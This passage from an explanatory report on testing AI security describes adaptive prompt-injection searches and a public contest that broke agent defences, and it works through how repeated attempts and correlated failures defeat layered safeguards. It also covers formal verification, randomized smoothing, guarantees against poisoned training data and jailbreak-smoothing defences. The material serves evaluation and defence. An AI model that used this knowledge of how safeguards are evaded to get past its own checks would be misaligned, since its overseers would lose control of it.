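| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
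| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A tester who used only that attack would have given every row a perfect score, including the row for the undefended model, although the search succeeded against that model in three quarters of the scenarios.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will probably block some attacks too, and it's unclear how much protection would remain after its developers tuned it for practical use.

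The tests of MELON also show how much an attacker can gain from knowing about a defence. On a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the scores aren't comparable across the twelve defences. Against one defence, success meant making the model print a fixed phrase, which is very different from making it leak private data. Each search ran only once per scenario, although results varied a lot between runs.

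The study also left out defences in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit fewer tasks, but the study gives no reason to think they are broken. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, combines a related idea with an ordinary defence. Conventional code outside the model determines which actions are allowed, using only trusted inputs, and is proven secure against every attack in the paper's threat model. The ordinary defence, which cleans up untrusted text, has no such proof. It resisted 94% of attacks on a held-out test set and 87% under adaptive red-teaming.

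### What a contest with 500 people found

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. In each challenge, an AI agent had a task, and participants tried to make it do something else by writing text that it would read. They could watch the agent work and try again. Shorter attacks scored higher, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked.

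In 29 scenarios, the contest participants and the automated search attacked the same defended systems. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants because it counts hundreds of them as a single attacker and gives the search one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

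Most individual submissions failed. With the MELON defence protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. A developer could truthfully say that MELON stops 99.6% of attacks, even though participants found 69 successful attacks on it across the models in the contest. The organisers hadn't told participants which defences they might face.

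### The arithmetic of persistence

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, in 500. If the safeguard stopped 99.9% of attempts, the chance over 500 attempts would still be 39%. To keep that chance below 1%, the safeguard could let through no more than about one attempt in 50,000.

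Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the true risk higher or lower. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually succeed sooner than these figures suggest. But an average success rate of 1% could mean that one harmful request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. Someone who wants one particular answer then has a 1% chance of getting it, however often they try. Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 tries, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

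For this reason, a tester should report the attacker's average success rate and also the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts on the same target. These figures would also show how much protection a limit on attempts gives. If a service closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker facing the safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts has about a 10% chance of success per account, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open another account.

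### Do layers of protection multiply?

Companies often put several safeguards around a language model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% should get past both. In general, if they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

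where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent. Two safeguards that each let through 10% would together let through 5.5% if ρ were 0.5, and the full 10% if it were 1.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this correlation for seven safeguards. These included a guard model (a separate language model that judges prompts and answers), a filter that blocks improbable text, and two probes that read the main model's internal computations. The attacker mainly targeted Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and tried to get it to comply with 100 harmful requests.

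They first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the same attack ran twice against the model with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the agreement between safeguards therefore came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, so the correlations alone don't show that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

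Every safeguard then received the same 800 attack prompts. The text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, and two more safeguards blocked 30 or fewer. The text filter did stop all 100 prompts that contained a machine-generated string of odd text, but the 800 prompts were fluent, so it had nothing to detect.

The most important result for someone running a service comes from attacking all the layers together. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attacks, compared with 74% for the bare model and 65% for the best of the six alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% by counting only the requests that got past all six in separate tests. The layers did help, but less than predicted. Four pairs of safeguards also let through more attacks than predicted, and none of those pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

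The guard model alone cut the attacker's success to 3%. Adding the other six brought it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time, so even the guard model's strength depended heavily on the attacker.

All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for the model without safeguards. They refused 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards change the model's input and so affect the others. On a larger set of 400 harmless requests, the seven safeguards together refused 398.

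These numbers shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems, whose models and filters are newer and whose operators would never accept so many refusals. On a second model that refused more readily, the correlations were too unstable to interpret, but the six layers still let through more than the separate tests predicted (6.3% against 1.3%). A certifier who receives separate test results for each layer should therefore ask for an attack on the whole system as deployed, rather than multiply those results.

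### What a failed attack shows, and what breaking a system costs

If a skilled team follows the whole procedure and finds no successful attack, the most the test can achieve, according to Nasr and colleagues, is a failure to prove that the defence is broken. The value of that result depends on how good the attempt was. Carlini and colleagues suggest running the same attack on a similar model without the defence. If it fails there too, the attack is probably at fault, and the test provides little evidence about the defence.

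Some would object that this standard is unfair, because real attackers have limited time and money, and a lock can be worth buying even if an expert can open it. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defence can work by requiring too much computation to break, as encryption does, but think that one which a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't qualify. That standard is reasonable for a system that guards something valuable, but probably too strict for a filter against casual misuse. Nasr and colleagues also say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

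Testers can answer the objection by measuring how much effort a break takes and letting the institution decide whether that is enough. The median tries in the table are a rough example. With MELON, the search needed a median of 110 tries on GPT-5 Mini instead of 58, a difference that would hardly slow an automated attacker. The medians can mislead, however, because they leave out the scenarios in which the search failed. Prompt Sandwiching lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 69%, yet the median also fell, to 38 tries. The defence may have stopped some of the slower attacks and left the quick ones.

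Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, can help estimate how much it costs to break a system. If skilled people know about a $20,000 reward and nobody claims it, finding a break probably costs more than that, or those who found one can sell it for more elsewhere. An unclaimed reward is very weak evidence of either if few people tried.

Any such figure is the cost of the cheapest attack found so far, and a better method can quickly lower it. The first successful attack may also cost far more than later ones, as with KataGo, where a strong player could repeat the attack by hand. An institution that relies on attacks being expensive therefore needs to know what an attack costs to discover and to repeat, and how quickly the provider can fix the weakness once the method is public.

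## What can be proved about a neural network's behaviour?

Unlike a failed attack, a proof also covers inputs that no attacker has thought of yet. For a classifier, researchers usually try to prove that no input within distance r of a given input x changes the predicted class:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here F(x) is the class the model predicts for x. A proof of this statement is called a robustness certificate for x, and r is its radius.

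Two measures of distance are common. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value, so a radius of 2/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value in an image by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 radius lets an attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little.

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that the network puts in a different class) or no answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which settle the question given enough time, from conservative ones, which sometimes can't prove a true property.

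### Interval bounds on a small network

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose y is the score for "stop sign" minus the score for "yield sign", so the network outputs "stop sign" whenever y is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.3), y is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

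If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The smallest y that these ranges allow is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. Since y can't fall below 0.2, the answer stays "stop sign" for every input in the region, even though nobody has tested any of them.

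This method, interval bound propagation, takes little computation because the verifier tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. But the bounds are often too wide. If each input can move by 0.2, the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.3 and the difference between −0.1 and 0.7. ReLU turns the second range into 0 to 0.7, so the bounds on y are 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and 1.3 − 0 = 1.3. Because the lower bound is negative, the result is inconclusive.

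In fact y never falls below 0.2 in this larger region. The intervals don't show this because they are computed as if the two ReLU terms could vary independently. The sum is smallest when x₁ is 0.4, and the difference is largest when x₁ is 0.8, but x₁ can't have both values at once. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

### Tighter bounds and branch and bound

A verifier can do better by tracking formulas as well as ranges, and by splitting the region into cases. In the example, the only uncertainty is the sign of x₁ − x₂. If the difference is positive or zero, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged, so x₁ cancels and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If the difference is negative, the second ReLU gives zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Since y is positive in both cases, the proof is complete.

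Splitting gets expensive in a larger network, because each ReLU with an uncertain sign can double the number of cases. Verifiers therefore try first to replace the bent graph of ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.7, the second ReLU in the example is at most 0.875(x₁ − x₂) + 0.0875. Subtracting this from x₁ + x₂ gives

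y ≥ 0.125x₁ + 1.875x₂ − 0.0875

which is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.15. This is enough to prove that y is positive without any splitting. Researchers call such a replacement a linear relaxation. It has its limits too, as the table of lower bounds on y shows.

| Each input moves by up to | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Splitting (exact minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
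| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

At 0.25, the relaxation gives a lower bound of exactly zero, which doesn't prove that y is positive, but splitting still proves it. At 0.3, y is not always positive, because the attacker can make it zero by setting x₂ to zero.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the region by that sign and computes a new bound for each part. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others until it has proved the property for the whole region, found a counterexample or run out of time. Good relaxations let the verifier drop parts early, which avoids all the cases that further splitting would create.

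### Why exact verification can take so long

A network with 300 uncertain ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, a number with 91 digits. Branch and bound usually avoids nearly all of them, but no known method always does. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for every such question would also give fast methods for many scheduling, routing and logic problems. Researchers have searched for such methods for decades without success, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

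A neural network can encode a logic problem. Suppose three inputs can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a rule requires that x₁ is true, x₂ is true, or x₃ is false. The expression ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 when the inputs break the rule and 0 when they satisfy it. A network can add up one such term for each of several hundred rules. Checking whether any input makes the total zero is then the same as checking whether all the rules can hold at once, which is the 3-SAT problem.

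*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test questions built in this way from random logic problems with up to 100 variables. Extra ReLUs rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Four of the thirteen competing verifiers solved all 100 questions, with about 100 seconds allowed for each. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many actual questions are much easier.

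The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Another set of questions in the competition came from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more ReLUs with uncertain signs. This makes the proof harder without changing whether the property is true.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of questions in the main part of the contest. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 sets.

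The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the sets. Where the organisers gave only a total time for a set, the time limit shown is an average.

| Network's task | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
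|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
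| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to how often verification works in practice, because the people who proposed the questions had often removed the easy ones. For CIFAR-100, for example, they dropped every image that a basic linear relaxation could handle. The questions in the last row range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every value in the image, and a region in which only a few pixels vary is much easier to cover. That row therefore doesn't show that verifiers can now handle any network with 138 million parameters.

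The transformers in the table have only two or three layers, yet the winning verifier could not settle 77 of the 200 questions about them. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply together values computed from the input, and these products are harder to enclose in straight lines than a ReLU. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result needs checking, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the contest, and the transformer set contains so few known counterexamples that a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

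The traffic-sign properties would matter most to someone examining a road-sign reader, but no verifier proved any of the 45. The networks are unusual because most of their parameters are +1 or −1, and the properties cover only three images for each of three networks. Still, the winning verifier found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, so those were false and even a better verifier could not have proved them.

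Ladner and colleagues also report on SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that attacks the network and then tries linear relaxations without splitting. SuperSimple proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. Splitting probably explains much of the gap, but SuperSimple also returned results on fewer sets, and removing easy questions put it at a disadvantage.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This suggests that building a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialised work.

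**Properties that cover the whole range of use.** Goodfellow and Papernot's objection that nobody can list all the inputs around which to verify is much weaker when each input is only a few numbers. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can state a rule for a large part of that five-dimensional space, and a verifier can check the rule everywhere in that part. No comparable description exists for all photographs of stop signs. When researchers first posed verification questions about the collision-avoidance networks, some took days and a few never finished. In 2026 three verifiers answered all 186 of them within the limit of 116 seconds. Another set of questions concerns whether a safety condition for a control system holds throughout its bounded range of states, which have two to six dimensions.

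**Training a network so that it can be verified.** Developers can also include the bounds in training, so that the network learns to keep them tight. For the contest, Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0%, the share of images for which the verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per value could alter the correct answer. Another network, tested with changes of up to 8/255, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best certified accuracy was 28.4%, for changes of only 1/255.

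A wider version of the first network did better on ordinary images, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be just as robust but harder to verify. An institution that ranks networks by certified accuracy will favour those that are easy to verify.

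**Errors in the verifiers.** Six verifiers besides ACT and the winner also gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, sometimes because a valid counterexample was missing. One of the six had 94 such answers, and the winner had one. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, and a different version of the software may round differently. For inputs very close to the boundary between two classes, the running network may therefore behave differently from what was proved. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check. Until verifiers do so, an institution could reasonably ask for the same result from two unrelated verifiers.

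### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues changed the classifier instead of analysing it. They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. This works for networks of any design because it requires no information about their internal structure.

The noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with standard deviation σ for each value in the image. Suppose the classifier calls a noisy copy of the image a stop sign with probability p, and all other answers together have probability 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays "stop sign" for every change whose Euclidean size is less than

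R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what the examiner knows. An attacker who shifts the image by some amount also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The clouds before and after overlap, so most of the copies that the classifier got right must still be likely after the shift. The classifier would do worst if it gave wrong answers exactly where the shift adds the most probability, which is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that worst case, the probability of "stop sign" after a shift of size d is

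Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a shift of size 1 in the input lowers the top class's probability under noise from 99% to 63% at worst, which is still a majority. At 1.16 the worst case reaches 50%, and beyond that the proof no longer holds. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no one can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone. A larger radius requires a classifier that classifies noisy inputs more reliably.

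A radius of 1.16 is small for a whole image when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528, or 0.003, which is about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. The attacker could instead shift 100 values by 25 levels each, a distance of about 1.0. A sticker that covers 1% of the image and shifts the values there by 100 levels produces a distance of about 15, far outside the radius.

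Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the examiner estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. The robustness certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image.

The size of the sample also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the examiner can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, with a stricter confidence level. The largest radius that n copies can support is

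R = σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Largest radius if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the last. In 2019, processing 100,000 copies of one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so a million would have taken about 18 minutes. Getting an answer from the smoothed classifier without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image to make the vote close, which doesn't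 produce a wrong answer but may prevent the system from answering.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. Ordinary classifiers also perform poorly on noisy images, so later researchers put a denoiser, a second network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images. They searched for noise that made these errors especially likely to mislead the classifier, then trained it on the resulting images. The table compares their certified accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with that of Cohen and colleagues. The figures in brackets are accuracies on ordinary images.

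| Radius (ℓ2) | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The improvement over six years is large, and Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results of their time. But they tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so a figure such as 64% could easily be nine points too high or too low. Their lead over the previous denoising method, which reached 59% at radius 1.0, may be partly luck. They also used only 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph and a σ of at most 1, which together limit the radius to 3.2. At radius 3.0, a photograph loses its robustness certificate if even a handful of its copies are classified differently, so using more copies might have raised the last figure.

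*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) compares what the main approaches require. Interval bounds and relaxations need special training, restrict the network's design and take more time and memory as the network grows. Smoothing needs many runs of the model, but these can happen in parallel.

A third approach uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change anywhere. In the small network above, y never changes by more than twice the largest movement of an input. Since y is 0.6 at (0.6, 0.3), it stays positive for any movement below 0.3, which is the exact radius. Finding this limit is hard for a large network, so developers usually find a limit for each layer and multiply them together. In the small network, this gives a limit of four instead of two, and so a radius of only 0.15. According to Cullen and colleagues, methods of this kind can be ten times faster than smoothing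 but often give smaller radii.

None of these methods shows that the predicted class is right, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

### Guarantees against poisoned training data

All these guarantees cover changes to the input of a trained model. They don't help if an attacker has altered the training data, for instance by adding mislabelled photographs of signs to a public collection. Developers can limit the damage by taking a vote among separately trained models, a method called deep partition aggregation.

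The developer divides the training data into, say, 100 subsets with no examples in common. A fixed rule assigns each example to a subset based only on its content, so adding one example never moves the others. The developer then trains one model on each subset, and the 100 models vote on every new input. Because each example is used to train only one model, an attacker who adds or removes k examples can change at most k votes.

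Suppose 70 models vote for "stop sign" and 30 for "yield sign". Each vote that the attacker changes takes one from the first group and adds one to the second, so the gap of 40 shrinks by two. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 49, and after 20 it is tied. In general the result survives k changes if

k < (n₁ − n₂)/2

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. In the example the answer is safe against 19 added or removed examples. A twentieth is harmless only if the rule for ties, which the developer has to fix in advance, favours "stop sign". Editing an existing example may count twice, because the edited version can land in a different subset.

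The guarantee holds whatever the bad examples look like, and it also covers a backdoor that the attacker plants with few enough of them. But 19 examples are only 0.04% of a collection of 50,000, and a spammer who reports legitimate mail in bulk could easily exceed that number. Each model also learns from only 1% of the data, which lowers its accuracy. Using more subsets gives more votes and allows a larger margin, but leaves each model with even less data. The method also assumes that the provider trained the models this way, so it gives no protection against a provider who tampers with them afterwards.

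Smoothing can also protect against tampering with training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds noise to the list of training labels, whereas Cohen and colleagues added it to an image. The noise flips labels at random, and the guarantee holds against an attacker who flips a limited number of them. The simplest version would require training a new model for every noisy list, so the method is practical only where developers can avoid most of that work.

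### Guarantees for language models

A guarantee for text has to specify which changes to the text it covers. Distance is a poor guide, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Noise is also hard to apply to text, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a token such as "stop" can't be changed by a small amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise therefore has no clear meaning for tokens, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't carry over directly.

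One solution is to verify a small filter instead of the language model. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification contest have about 4,000 parameters. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate, much larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated variants of a sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They drew the smallest box containing all the variants in the 30-dimensional space, and asked verifiers to prove that every point in the box is classified correctly.

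The winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, with a limit of 20 seconds per question. The proofs may not apply to a rewording that the researchers didn't generate, because it may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may be a set of numbers that no real sentence produces. The larger model that turns sentences into numbers also remains unverified.

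For full-size language models, the best-known guarantee against jailbreaks comes from a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of the user's prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. The idea is that some attacks depend on an exact string of odd characters and stop working when a few of them change.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal statement. It considers a prompt that consists of a harmful request and an added attack string, and it assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the string have changed. The probability that a random copy has enough changes then follows from the length of the prompt and the share of characters that the defence alters. If that probability is a, the attack fails in at least half of N copies with probability

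Σ C(N, t) aᵗ(1 − a)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For example, if a is 0.8 and the defence uses 11 copies, the result is 98.8%. If a is only 0.4, it drops to 25%, which is worse than using a single copy.

This guarantee covers only attacks that fit the assumption, whereas a robustness certificate for an image covers every change of a stated size. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested the assumption on two kinds of attack, one that searches for strings of characters and one that rewrites the request in fluent language. It found that the assumption rarely holds in practice, because attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

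The paper therefore replaces it with a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. In the example above, an ε of 0.2 lowers each copy's chance of stopping the attack from 0.8 to 0.64, and the guarantee for 11 copies falls from 98.8% to 83%. This figure is more believable, but ε comes from measurements on known attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a prompt that still works after many characters have changed, and such a prompt may have a much larger ε. The proof therefore covers only attacks that resemble the measured ones, and the defence needs adaptive testing as much as an unproven one does.

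With 11 copies, the service runs the language model 11 times for every answer, and the random changes can also garble legitimate requests. Stopping a fluent attack takes more changes than stopping one that uses odd strings, because people and machines can usually understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. Enough changes to stop a fluent attack may also make ordinary requests hard to understand.

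*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and reports that its own method withstands both established and adaptive attacks. The method needs only black-box access, so a company could use it with any language model, including one whose parameters are secret, but the guarantee covers the same prompts whichever model is used. An institution given such a result should ask for the exact set of altered prompts it covers, any assumption about how attacks fail, and the number of model runs per answer.

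## Does a robustness certificate make a system secure?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics behind robustness certificates but argue that certificates don't yet make a model secure, because people take them to prove more than they do. They also argue that publishing certificates may even help an attacker.

### Attacked inputs can have certificates too

A robustness certificate gives a distance from an input within which the model's answer doesn't change. Researchers often describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is right only if the model's answer for the starting input is correct. Researchers can check that in a laboratory test, where they know the correct answers, but not when a car is reading road signs that nobody has labelled in advance and that someone may already have altered.

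The small network from earlier answers "stop sign" when y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is positive and "yield sign" when y is negative. At (0.6, 0.3) it answers "stop sign" with a radius of 0.3. Suppose this answer is correct and an attacker moves the input to (0.6, −0.3). Now y is −0.6, so the network answers "yield sign", again with a radius of 0.3. The proof is correct, because every input within 0.3 of the altered one gets the answer "yield sign". The original input is 0.6 away, so it lies outside that region.

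The certificate does rule out smaller attacks. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most r, and the altered input x′ has a radius R(x′) larger than r. The original input x must then lie inside that radius, so

‖x − x′‖ ≤ r < R(x′) implies F(x) = F(x′)

and the attack hasn't changed the answer. But the model may have been wrong about the original, and nothing forces a real attacker to stay within r.

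*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that this happens with real images. Its attack smoothly lightens or darkens parts of a picture while keeping the colour balance, a change that is large in Euclidean distance but hard for a person to notice. The attack also looks for altered images whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong answer, because randomized smoothing gives such images a large radius. The stronger version of the attack found a misclassified altered image for every original on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. The table compares average radii.

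| Images | Noise (σ) | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, an operator who rejected images with a small radius to catch attacks would probably reject more ordinary images than attacked ones. On ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, this would catch some attacks, although the two groups' radii overlap a lot. The ImageNet attack also tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong answers for each image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Cullen and colleagues say that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certificates, but that no theory supports relying on this.

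### Large radii and useless classifiers

Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that ignores the picture it receives and gives one fixed answer with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing gives every picture a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.34. Every picture therefore has a robustness certificate, but if there are ten equally common classes, 90% of the answers are wrong.

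Less extreme versions of this problem may matter more in practice. Two small photographs, one of a distant 30 speed-limit sign and one of a distant 80 sign, may differ in only a few pixels. If the classifier's radius around the first photograph is larger than the distance to the second, the classifier must give both the same answer and so get one wrong. A larger radius is therefore better only up to a point that depends on how far apart the classes are. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because all the other images in a collection could lie within that distance, or none of them.

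The measure of distance matters as well. An ℓ∞ certificate with a radius of 8/255 covers an attacker who shifts every colour value in the picture by 8 levels, but not one who shifts a single value by 9. In general, if a certificate has radius r in one norm, ℓp, and an attacker works in another, ℓq, the guarantee covers changes only up to

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

where d is the number of values in the input. An attacker can also rotate or shift the whole picture slightly. A person may hardly notice, but so many values change that the new picture is usually far outside any radius a verifier can prove.

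### Certificates as a guide for attackers

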